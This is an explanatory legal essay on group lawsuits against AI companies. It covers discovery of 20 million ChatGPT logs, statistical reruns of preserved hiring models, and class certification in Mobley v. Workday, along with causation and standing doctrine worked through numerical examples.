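The publishers suing OpenAI had more success getting logs. They wanted to search ChatGPT's past conversations to find out how often it reproduced their articles. The first obstacle was that chats were being deleted, so in 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order that June, over OpenAI's objection that it intruded on users' privacy.

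The parties then disputed how many conversations OpenAI would hand over. The publishers asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million, about 0.5% of those it had preserved, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On November 7 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She considered the seemingly irrelevant conversations necessary for a complete analysis, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In December she refused to reconsider, again finding that removing identities and restricting who could see the logs protected users well enough, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure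 of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. On January 5, 2026 Judge Stein affirmed her rulings, which he found "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

The irrelevant conversations matter because they let the publishers work out how common copying was and check what OpenAI's search terms would have missed. If OpenAI had produced only the conversations that matched those terms, the publishers could have counted only the copying in those conversations.

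The size of the sample also helped OpenAI, which told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The court has not ruled on the claim. Even at that rate, the full set of preserved conversations would contain about 4,800 instances, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3,100 to 7,100, if the sample was random and made up 0.5% of the set.

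The publishers have also asked for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If they are right, the orders took longer to obtain than they should have, and these plaintiffs could afford a long fight.

These orders are a helpful precedent for people who sue a chatbot company as a group, but they don't solve every problem. Unlike the publishers, a consumer class needs to know who typed the questions, at least by the time it sends out notices and money. Removing names protects privacy while the experts measure the rate, but the company must keep a way to match the conversations to accounts later. Software can also find exact copying much more easily than reckless medical advice. Reading all 20 million conversations at one minute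 each would take 333,000 hours, so the experts would have to use another model to sort them. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would produce about 2,000 false alarms, so people would have to check the flagged conversations.

### Running the model again

Logs record what a system did, but may not show why. An older applicant's low score might reflect age or a missing qualification. If the plaintiffs can get access to the model, they can separate the two by running it again with the age changed. Cen and colleagues suggest that in a hiring case, the minimum access might be the ability to query the system, information on how the employer used it, such as the prompt, and possibly a sample of applications. A test based on that access would go like this:

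1. **Preserve the system.** The company keeps the weights, prompt, settings and any information that the model looked up. The experts replay some logged applications to check that the preserved system behaves like the one in the logs.
2. **Draw a random sample of real applications** from the period in dispute, so that neither side can choose convenient ones.
3. **Copy each application and change one feature**, such as the graduation year.
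4. **Run both versions many times** if a language model does the scoring. Otherwise one run of each is enough.
5. **Compare the pass rates**, and calculate how much of the difference could be due to the choice of sample.

Suppose the experts draw 1,000 applications from people over forty and run each version 20 times, for 40,000 runs in all. The originals pass the screen in 24% of runs, and the copies with a later graduation year pass in 30%. For each application, the experts subtract the original's pass rate from the copy's. If the mean of these differences is 6 percentage points, their standard deviation s is 30 points and n is the number of applications, then

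95% confidence interval = mean ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n = 6 ± 1.96 × 30 ÷ √1,000,

or about 4.1 to 7.9 points. Zero is well outside the interval, so the choice of applications is an unlikely explanation for the gap. An expert who treated all 40,000 runs as separate applicants would get a narrower interval, about 5.1 to 6.9, but it would be wrong, because 20 runs of one application are not 20 applicants. At two cents a run the computing would cost $800, far less than the expert's time.

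Researchers can question a preserved model thousands of times under identical conditions, which they can't do with a human manager. A manager who saw the same résumé 40 times would remember it, and one who knew about the lawsuit would be careful. Nobody could restore the manager's mood, workload and opinions from a morning three years earlier, either. Researchers do send employers matched pairs of fictitious résumés, which can reveal bias across many employers, but this method doesn't allow the same repeated testing of one manager. The company can also use tests of the preserved model to defend itself.

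The test works less well for chatbots with memory. A reply may depend on months of earlier conversations, a web page that has since changed, or a document the user uploaded. Without that context, the experts are testing a different input, even if they have the right model weights.

A company that has retired an old version of its AI after an update may argue that running it again is impossible or too expensive. Plaintiffs therefore need to demand preservation early, often before they know which version caused the harm. Cen and colleagues would let a company offer other evidence in place of a retired model, but only if it served the same purpose.

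Because outputs are random, a rerun can't show which answer a particular person received, and it may miss rare faults. When r runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ r. After 40,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 13,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 7,500 failures daily. For faults that rare, the 20 million logs are much better evidence.

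The most serious limit for discrimination claims is that changing one feature may miss the bias. A model might give no weight to graduation years but give higher scores for software skills that older applicants are less likely to list. The edited copies would then score the same as the originals, even though older applicants would still fail more often. To catch this, the experts would have to run the real applications unchanged and compare the results for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. They would need the applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs would again need the data that Workday's customers hold. Changing several features together would also help, though it can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a recent graduate with thirty years of experience.

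Even a perfect test measures only the software's average effect, so it can't show what would have happened to a particular applicant when a human recruiter made the final choice.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Evidence also has to be admissible at trial. An expert who presents a rerun must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires enough data and a reliable method, reliably applied. The rule also covers an AI tool the expert used, such as a model that sorted the logs. But it does not clearly cover a witness who presents an AI system's conclusion without being able to explain it.

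The federal judiciary drafted Rule 707 to apply the standards for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and was divided, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Plaintiffs' lawyers worried that the draft would cover routine evidence such as location data, and others feared that the cost of experts would favor the richer side. In May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) chose not to advance the rule. It narrowed the text from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence and added that the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain it.

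No such rule is in force. After the May decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date for one more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium to consider whether it needs the rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The delay probably matters less to group lawsuits than it sounds. Plaintiffs offer a chatbot's dangerous reply as evidence of what the company's product did, not as an expert opinion for the jury to believe. Their statistical evidence will nearly always come from an expert, whose testimony Rule 702 already covers. The draft could still have helped them indirectly. The committee's note would tell judges to ask what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output.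 A company that wanted to use its system's conclusions in court would have had a reason to keep the logs and old versions that its opponents also need.

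## Certifying the group, with the Workday hiring case as the test

After gathering evidence, the people suing ask the judge to certify the group. In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants who allege that Workday's screening software discriminates asked for certification in September 2026, and the judge has not yet decided. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls the case the first to broadly challenge the algorithms behind such software. The case is also the fullest test so far of whether an AI system counts as one policy when every customer can set it up differently.

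### One man's hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has depression and anxiety. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his applying, which suggested that nobody had read the application. In February 2023 he sued Workday on behalf of applicants who were Black, over forty or disabled.

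Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley first had to show that discrimination law covered the company. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it failed to show this. After he rewrote it, she rejected his arguments that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. But she let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the work of rejecting applicants to Workday's software. She added that Workday would not be liable if the software merely applied an employer's own criteria, like a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by age.

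The remaining claim was disparate impact, which means that a practice affects a protected group unequally, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley has to identify the practice he is challenging and show that it caused a significant disparity. This kind of claim suits cases about software well because he doesn't have to prove a motive.

His hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, gives figures that the applicants took from a Workday witness. In 2024 people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday, and employers made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. For someone with average chances who applied 100 times,

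chance of no offers = (1 − 27 ÷ 356)^100 ≈ 0.0004,

or roughly one in 2,700. But if a million people each sent 100 applications, about 370 of them would fail every time through bad luck alone, and others would fail because they had applied for jobs they were unlikely to get. Mobley's record justified looking into the software, but proving bias takes a comparison of many applicants.

### A low first bar

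For Mobley's federal age claim to proceed as a collective action, the workers who opt in must be "similarly situated", meaning that they share some legal or factual similarity that would help resolve their claims. Federal judges in California usually decide this in two stages. Early in the case, the judge looks mainly at the complaint and perhaps sworn statements, and asks little more than whether the similarity is plausible. If it is, the only consequence is that workers receive a notice inviting them to join. After discovery, the employer can ask the judge to decertify the collective, and employers typically do, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The judge then examines the evidence closely.

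*Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion* (Mobley, 2025) requested preliminary certification, supported by statements from four other applicants over forty: Jill Hughes, Vanessa Knight-Bell, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and Richard Lieb Jr. They had sent hundreds of applications through Workday and received almost nothing but rejections. Workday argued that Mobley should have to produce more evidence than usual because discovery had already begun. Judge Lin refused to require it. She reasoned that a company could otherwise make certification harder just by negotiating a longer discovery period beforehand, or could withhold important documents until it had won.

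The judge therefore certified the collective based on what the applicants alleged, without deciding whether Workday's software was biased or even whether it treated everyone alike.

### The order of May 16, 2025

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the applicants had plausibly described a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them. If the system disadvantages people over forty, it disadvantages them as a group, and common evidence can prove it. She quoted the Supreme Court's footnote about biased tests, which the Court had repeated in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*.

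Workday replied that it didn't recommend anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. Judge Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, which shows the employer an applicant's fit as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a person at the employer made the final decision. She left the lawyers to work out whether a "good" score would count too. The answer could change the group a great deal, since some people with a "good" score may have gained from the software.

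Workday's better argument was that employers differ. They can turn the AI features on or off, and the effect of a feature might depend on who already works at the company. Judge Lin addressed the first difference by limiting the group to people whose applications the AI had processed, with a result that reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. She accepted that the effect might vary among employers, and that some might show none. But she noted that nearly every large disparate impact case has such differences, and that statistics can still prove an overall effect. In an earlier case against Costco over promotions, the company's expert wanted to examine each region separately, but the court relied on nationwide figures because senior management had set the promotion practices.

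An overall effect can hide large differences between employers, though. Suppose that 100 employers of equal size use the software, and that it cuts older applicants' chance of an interview by 10 percentage points at 20 of them and has no effect at the other 80. The average effect is (20 × 10 + 80 × 0) ÷ 100 = 2 points. An expert could truthfully report that the software harms older applicants on average, even though it had no effect on 80% of them.

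Workday also objected that the applicants weren't alike, since some had lacked the minimum qualifications for jobs, left clues about their age off their applications, or received interviews. Judge Lin replied that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal footing, which doesn't depend on who would have got the job. This reasoning holds even if most rejected applicants would have failed under any ranking, but only when applicants who plan to use Workday again seek a court order to stop the practice. Their qualifications could matter again if they ask for money. Judge Lin suggested that a trial could first decide liability and any court order for the whole group, and then consider each person's losses.

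Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so a notice might invite claims from hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin rejected this argument: "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." Under her ruling, a vendor can't escape a group lawsuit at this stage merely because its product reached so many people. The figure also counts applications rather than people. If the average applicant sent 20, it would represent 55 million people, including those under forty and those whose applications the AI never processed.

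### How 15,000 people joined

Workday next tried to keep HiredScore, software from a company it had acquired, out of the case. It described HiredScore as a "separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", according to People Matters. In July 2025 Judge Lin included applicants whom HiredScore's AI features had scored, ranked or screened, and left the differences between the products for the decertification stage.

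The court then had to find the members. In May Judge Lin had expected to notify them directly. Workday hosted the applications, could see which customers had turned on AI features, and had contracts that let it open confidential data under a court order. Where the employer hadn't recorded an applicant's age, a graduation year could stand in for it. The plan she adopted in August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), relied much more on the applicants:

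1. The plaintiffs pay for advertisements on social media. Anyone who responds fills in an online form, listing the employers they applied to through Workday since September 2020.
2. An outside administrator checks those employers against Workday's list of customers that used AI features. If one matches, the applicant may join the lawsuit.
3. The lawyers ask the employers whether the AI recommended each person who joined. By the final certification stage, the plaintiffs have to show that it did not.

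Applicants had to type the employers' names into the form themselves. A menu of Workday's customers would have made the form easier to fill in, but Judge Lin accepted that revealing the customer list could harm Workday, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) explains. Workday had to pay for matching the names by hand.

More than 15,000 people joined, which makes the lawsuit large, but they are probably a tiny share of those eligible. Even if only 10 million people qualified, 15,000 would be 0.15% of them. To join, an applicant had to see the advertisement, remember employers from as long as five years earlier, and let the lawyers reveal their name to companies they might still want to work for. Members of a class action would not have to do any of this, which is partly why the applicants also want one.

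### Doubts about the lawyers

The applicants' request for a class action was due on January 16, 2026. A week earlier, their lawyers asked for six more months. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received a list of customers in October but hadn't subpoenaed any of them. They had apparently left whole volumes of Workday's documents unopened for months, and they never filed the arguments that the magistrate judge requested in a dispute over customer data and bias testing.

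Judge Lin canceled the deadline because Workday was also still producing documents, but she questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could meet Rule 23's adequacy requirement. The lawyers disputed the criticism and were discussing help from other firms and the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

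Several of the current gaps in the applicants' evidence involve data that those customers hold. Subpoenas in October 2025 might not have filled the gaps, since several employers later told the applicants to ask Workday, but they would have given the applicants' lawyers more time to fight for the data.

### Two rulings on the law in 2026

Workday argued in January that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Judge Lin disagreed on March 6, partly because the federal agency that enforces the law has long read it to cover them. The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls the company's arguments "sketchy". But the trade publication HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, have read the law the way Workday does. In July the U.S. District Court for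 the Northern District of California refused to let the company appeal the issue early to the Ninth Circuit. The age collective could therefore win at trial and still lose everything on appeal over this issue, which is unrelated to AI.

California law may offer a second route. By 2026 three other plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and the case included claims of sex discrimination and claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the Act couldn't protect people who lived outside California and applied for jobs outside the state. On June 22 Judge Lin rejected this argument because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a company acting for an employer is liable for its own conduct, whether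 or not the employer is also liable.

If that reading survives, it could help the group considerably. Differences among state laws often make it hard to certify a nationwide class, but a single California law covering everything Workday does from its headquarters would apply the same way to applicants in Ohio and San Francisco. However, Judge Lin struck two additions to the case that she had not authorized, including a claim that Workday discriminated in its own hiring.

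Private lawsuits have become more important to disparate impact law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in enforcement, as Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

### Workday's case against the group

On November 10, 2026, Workday filed its opposition to the class action and asked Judge Lin to decertify the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied for thousands of openings at hundreds of employers over six years, and that a recruiter or manager at the employer decided whom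 to reject each time. Whether Workday acted as the employer's agent would therefore depend on the job.

Workday also denies that the group is challenging one system. The case now concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening; and Fetch, which finds past applicants a recruiter might want to consider. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which to turn on and how to configure them.

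This is a good argument against putting all three features in one class. A finding that Candidate Skills Match marks down older people would prove nothing about Spotlight if the two share no code or training data. Fetch may not cause the same kind of harm, because someone it overlooks may not have applied for the new opening. But a judge can divide a class into one subclass per feature, so the argument doesn't rule out a group lawsuit over any single feature.

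Workday's challenge to the collective is more dangerous. The company says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. The administrator was supposed to admit only people who had applied to at least one employer that used the AI features, but that employer may have turned them on only for certain jobs or at certain times. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed. So the lack of evidence doesn't show that these people went unscored, and many of their scores may still exist. But Judge Lin put the burden of proof on the applicants, and a year of unsuccessful requests for customers' data won't meet it.

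Workday adds that the applicants' expert didn't analyze age, because the data the applicants obtained didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the age collective lacks evidence of a disparity and of its cause, two of the three things a disparate impact claim requires. Graduation years were supposed to stand in for the missing ages. The lack of age data doesn't directly affect the race and sex claims, though someone would need to give an opinion on causation for those too.

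Workday's last comparison is weaker. In their statements to the court, the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday takes this as a sign that the features made no difference. But most applications fail everywhere. Suppose that older applicants get an offer 8% of the time without the software and 6% of the time with it. Out of 100 applications, 92 would fail at employers without the software and 94 at employers with it, and no applicant could notice the difference. A common formula gives the number of applications to each kind of employer that a study would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap:

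n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Here n is about 2,550. A general impression that most employers said no can't do the work of such a study.

The same division among employers might help the applicants, if they had the data. An expert could measure how far older applicants fall behind similarly qualified younger ones at the 112 employers and subtract the corresponding gap at the other 500. With invented numbers, a gap of 6 percentage points at the first group and 2 at the second would suggest that the software accounts for 4 points. Employers that choose AI screening may differ in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they turned it on would be even better.

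### The applicants' case for it

The applicants filed their request for a class action on September 14, 2026. Besides older people, they want to represent Black applicants, women and people with disabilities. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces to identify desirable candidates, so if a company has mostly hired young white men, its software favors young white men. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess only job qualifications. The applicants also point to rejections within hours as a sign that software, rather than a person, screened them. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race to software that had no field for it.

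The applicants first use Workday's own marketing to answer its claim that it decided nothing. Judge Lin noted in her 2025 order that Workday's website promised to save employers time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". She had already held that software can take part in a hiring decision by recommending some people over others, even if a person makes the final choice. California law strengthens the applicants' position because Workday's liability depends on its own conduct. A jury could consider what Workday's software did for employers in general without first deciding whether each employer discriminated.

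The applicants can rely on Judge Lin's definition of the group to address differences among customers. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* reports that parts of the University of Maryland system use Workday for human resources but not its AI screening. People who applied only there would be outside the group. Someone who applied to an employer that did use the screening would be inside it, however much weight the employer gave to the score. Baltimore County, another customer, says that its own staff review qualifications and decide whom to hire. That might have reduced the damage from a biased score there, but the score would still be biased.

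The alleged training method is harder to fit into a class action. If the AI learns from each employer's workforce, it may favor young people at one company and experienced people at another, so the applicants' explanation of the bias would also explain why the software's behavior varies. The applicants can reply that Workday's choice to have the AI imitate existing staff everywhere is the common policy. That would make the case look a little like the one against Wal-Mart, except that Workday's method is a specific procedure, which an expert can test on many workforces.

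### When a configurable tool is one policy

Configurable settings differ in how they affect the group. An on-off switch changes who belongs to it, but everyone in it still faced the same feature. If employers choose how to use a score, everyone's score may be biased in the same way, but the consequences range from nothing to automatic rejection. If employers can change how the software calculates the score, the bias may differ from one employer to another. Judge Lin's spreadsheet is the extreme case, in which the employer supplies the whole rule and the vendor only carries it out.

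Suppose that Candidate Skills Match gives 10% of older applicants a lower label than equally skilled younger ones. One employer interviews only people labeled "strong", another reads every application but starts with the "strong" ones, and a third ignores the labels. Whether the software mislabels older people has the same answer at all three, which seems enough for commonality and for an order to correct the labels. A damages class faces a serious obstacle, though, because who lost an interview depends on how each employer used the labels, and at the second employer it may also depend on whether the recruiter was tired by the time they reached the applications with lower labels.

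The applicants therefore seem to have the strongest argument for certifying a class that challenges one feature, includes only people whom that feature scored, and asks for a change in the software. Their argument weakens with each feature they add and each setting that alters the calculation. As with the Meta Pixel, much depends on how many customers changed the defaults, so the applicants need a record of each customer's settings over time, or at least a good sample of those records.

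### What the hearing could decide

Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she decertifies the age collective, the people who joined will have to pursue their claims individually. Few are likely to, since each would have to pay for an expert. The named plaintiffs' own claims would continue. If she leaves the collective in place, a single trial could decide for more than 15,000 people whether Workday's AI disadvantages applicants over forty. People who didn't join would benefit directly only if the court ordered changes to the software.

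A class seeking only a court order would reach far more people, though it would pay past applicants nothing. A damages class of millions would threaten Workday much more and might push it to settle. Bussing suspects that the company is already narrowing the issues to settle before the case sets a precedent that would hurt its business. Judge Lin could also certify a smaller class, such as one covering only Candidate Skills Match. Whichever side loses on certification can ask the Ninth Circuit to review the decision immediately, though the court may decline.

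If the judge refuses to certify a class, her reasons will matter to other AI companies. If she refuses because these lawyers never obtained applicants' ages or scores, another group could try again with better evidence. A ruling that software isn't one policy when customers can configure it would have larger consequences. Other judges wouldn't have to follow it, but vendors would have a reason to add settings whether or not customers wanted them. Applicants would then find it harder to sue as a group, even when an employer never touched those settings and ran the same software as before.

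## Proving that the AI caused each person's harm

Even if the applicants suing Workday win certification and prove that its software marks down older people, most of them will not know whether it changed the outcome of their applications, because employers reject most applications anyway. Uniform behavior can make it almost certain that a company harmed a thousand people without showing who they are.

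Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused a particular person's harm. A study of 50,000 patients may show that a drug can cause strokes, but not that it caused one patient's stroke, since people who never took it have strokes too. When a court won't let a group's claims proceed together, specific causation is usually the reason.

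### From a group's risk to one person's odds

Courts often connect the two with relative risk, or RR, which is the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. If 30 in 10,000 patients who take the drug have a stroke, compared with 20 in 10,000 who don't, the relative risk is 1.5. Of the 30 strokes, 20 would have happened anyway, so the drug caused 10, and the chance that it caused any particular one is 10 ÷ 30. In general,

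probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

At a relative risk of 2, the probability of causation is exactly one half. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, a plaintiff can therefore prove causation with statistics alone only if the relative risk is above 2. In a 1995 ruling on the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, the Ninth Circuit required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts treat a doubled risk as a useful guide and let a plaintiff with a lower figure support the claim by ruling out other causes.

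Now suppose 10,000 older people apply for jobs. A fair filter would reject 6,000 of them, and a biased filter rejects 7,000. If the bias helps none of them, it caused exactly 1,000 of the rejections. The relative risk is 7,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 1.17, and the probability of causation is 1,000 ÷ 7,000, or 1 in 7. On these figures alone, a fair filter would probably have rejected each of the 7,000 too, so each of them loses the case, and the company pays nobody even though it harmed 1,000 people.

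Even if the filter rejected all 10,000 people, the relative risk would be 1.67 and the probability of causation 40%, still below one half. When the AI helps nobody, the probability cannot exceed the share of people who would have escaped the harm without it, which here is 4,000 out of 10,000. Workday's customers made roughly one job offer for every 13 applications. If fair treatment would have produced offers at that rate, the probability that bias kept an average applicant from getting a particular job could not exceed 1 in 13, or about 8%. The more-likely-than-not rule therefore protects companies most when many people compete for few places, which is also when companies have the most reason to use software to sort them.

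The formula assumes that the exposed and unexposed people are alike in other ways, and that nothing else about the plaintiff makes the average misleading. It also assumes that the exposure did not merely bring forward a harm that was coming anyway, and that it protected nobody. The last assumption is less safe than it sounds. If the biased filter let through 200 older applicants whom the fair one would have rejected, it must have wrongly rejected 1,200 others to reach the same total of 7,000. At the extreme, it could have rejected all 4,000 whom the fair filter would have passed and let through 3,000 whom the fair filter would have rejected. The totals alone are therefore consistent with anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000 victims, or a probability of causation from 14% to 57%. A filter that penalizes age is unlikely to help thousands of older people, but one that scores them almost at random might.

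### Finding the thousand

The calculation treats the 7,000 rejected applicants as interchangeable because it leaves out what their applications contain. Experts could tell them apart by rerunning the applications on a preserved copy of the filter with the bias removed. If the filter always gives an application the same score, 1,000 of the 7,000 would now pass, and the experts could identify them by name. If a language model does the scoring, its scores can vary between runs, so the experts would have a probability for each person. An applicant who passes the corrected filter in 80% of runs was probably a victim of the bias.

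The hard part is deciding what "with the bias removed" means. One expert might delete graduation years, another might retrain the model on more balanced data, and a third might lower the cut-off for older applicants. Each method would produce a different list, so whether someone won could depend on which expert the jury believed. If the employer could hold only a limited number of interviews, it would also have to raise the cut-off to fit in the extra older candidates, and some of the 1,000 would drop off the list again.

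A later human decision can leave causation unproven even if everyone accepts the list. Suppose recruiters interview one in five of the people who pass the filter and hire one in twenty. The bias then deprived the 1,000 applicants of about 200 interviews and 50 jobs. Since nobody can know whom the recruiters would have hired, each person on the list has about a 5% chance of having lost a job, which is lower than the 1 in 7 they started with. And if the recruiters read every application regardless of its score, the filter may not have harmed anyone.

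Employment law makes this easier by shifting the burden of proof. In Teamsters v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court held that once plaintiffs prove a pattern of deliberate discrimination, the employer must show that it would have rejected a particular applicant anyway. If courts applied the same rule to a biased filter, the company would want the rerun more than the applicants would, since it could defeat 6,000 of the 7,000 claims, and it would have a good reason to keep the old version. People suing over a chatbot's advice generally have no such presumption.

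### The alert that nobody read

Federal courts also require plaintiffs to have standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to an automated product that had made the same kind of mistake about thousands of people.

TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an add-on that checked customers against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names. When both matched, TransUnion put an alert on the person's credit report. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, and the salesman refused to sell it to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her name. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with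 alerts in their files, and a jury awarded each of them about $7,337, or $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

Although the system treated all 8,185 class members the same way, the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them could recover for the alert. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to outside businesses during the seven months covered by the case. The other 6,332 had equally misleading alerts, but no business had received them in that time. The majority compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer. At the appeals court's figure of about $4,921 per person, a class of 1,853 would receive $9.1 million instead of $40 million.

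Many AI outputs are never used. If an employer never looks at the scores that its hiring software produces, a rejected applicant may have received a biased score without being injured by it. In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the 6,332 class members whose alerts were never sent to a business argued that the alerts had at least put them at risk, but the Supreme Court majority would not award damages for a risk that never materialized. It accepted that people can seek a court order to prevent a harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

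Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that rules of this kind fit machine learning badly. A model learns from data about a population, so the source of the harm is collective, but American courts look for an injury to an individual. A man wrongly arrested after a faulty face match can sue over his arrest, but nobody has a way to demand that the developer throw out the biased training data. This is a fair criticism of the available remedies but a less convincing argument for damages, because an alert that no dealer saw cannot have stopped anyone from buying a car.

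TransUnion's records made it easy to sort the class members, and both sides agreed on the figure of 1,853 before trial. If a company doesn't record who saw a model's output, everyone has to guess who did. Some people can sue in state court instead, because Article III does not bind state courts. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that TransUnion's victory might therefore be worth little.

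### Averages in place of missing records

When a company has kept no records, a group can sometimes use an average. In Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016), more than 3,300 workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time. The workers' expert made 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in one department and about 21 in another. The Supreme Court let every worker use these averages, because a worker who sued alone could have used them to fill the gap in Tyson's records.

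This could help people whose chatbot logs no longer exist, but only if the law behind their claim would let one person suing alone rely on an average. Wage law has allowed that since 1946. The workers also did similar jobs in similar gear, whereas chatbot users range from students fixing spreadsheets to people in crisis, so a jury could learn much less about any one user from an average rate of dangerous advice.

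Tyson Foods is also a real example of a case in which the total was known but the victims were not. The workers' second expert estimated that they were owed $6.7 million and that 212 of them were owed nothing. The jury awarded $2.9 million, apparently because it decided that workers spent less time on the gear than the averages suggested. If so, more than 212 workers had no unpaid overtime, but nobody could tell which ones. Chief Justice John Roberts warned in a separate opinion that federal courts cannot order relief for "any uninjured plaintiff, class action or not". Five years later, the TransUnion majority quoted those words as the rule.

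### Uninjured people in the class

In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court left open whether a judge may certify a class that includes uninjured people and exclude them later. The Court agreed to decide this in *Laboratory Corp. of America v. Davis* (2025), a suit by blind patients over check-in kiosks that they could not use. California law offers at least $4,000 for this kind of violation, but some blind patients would have gone to the front desk even if they could have used the kiosks. On June 5, 2025, the Court dismissed the case without deciding the question. Howe explains in *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards* that the trial court had approved two different class definitions at different points, so the case did not clearly raise the question.

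Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented from the dismissal and would have ruled that federal courts may not certify a damages class that includes uninjured members, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition On Uninjured Class Members As Improvidently Granted* (2025). The patients' lawyer had told the justices that such a rule could also hurt companies. According to National Law Review, he argued that a company that wins a class action currently doesn't have to worry about further suits from class members, but under a strict rule, a member could say the federal court never had power over the claim and sue again in state court.

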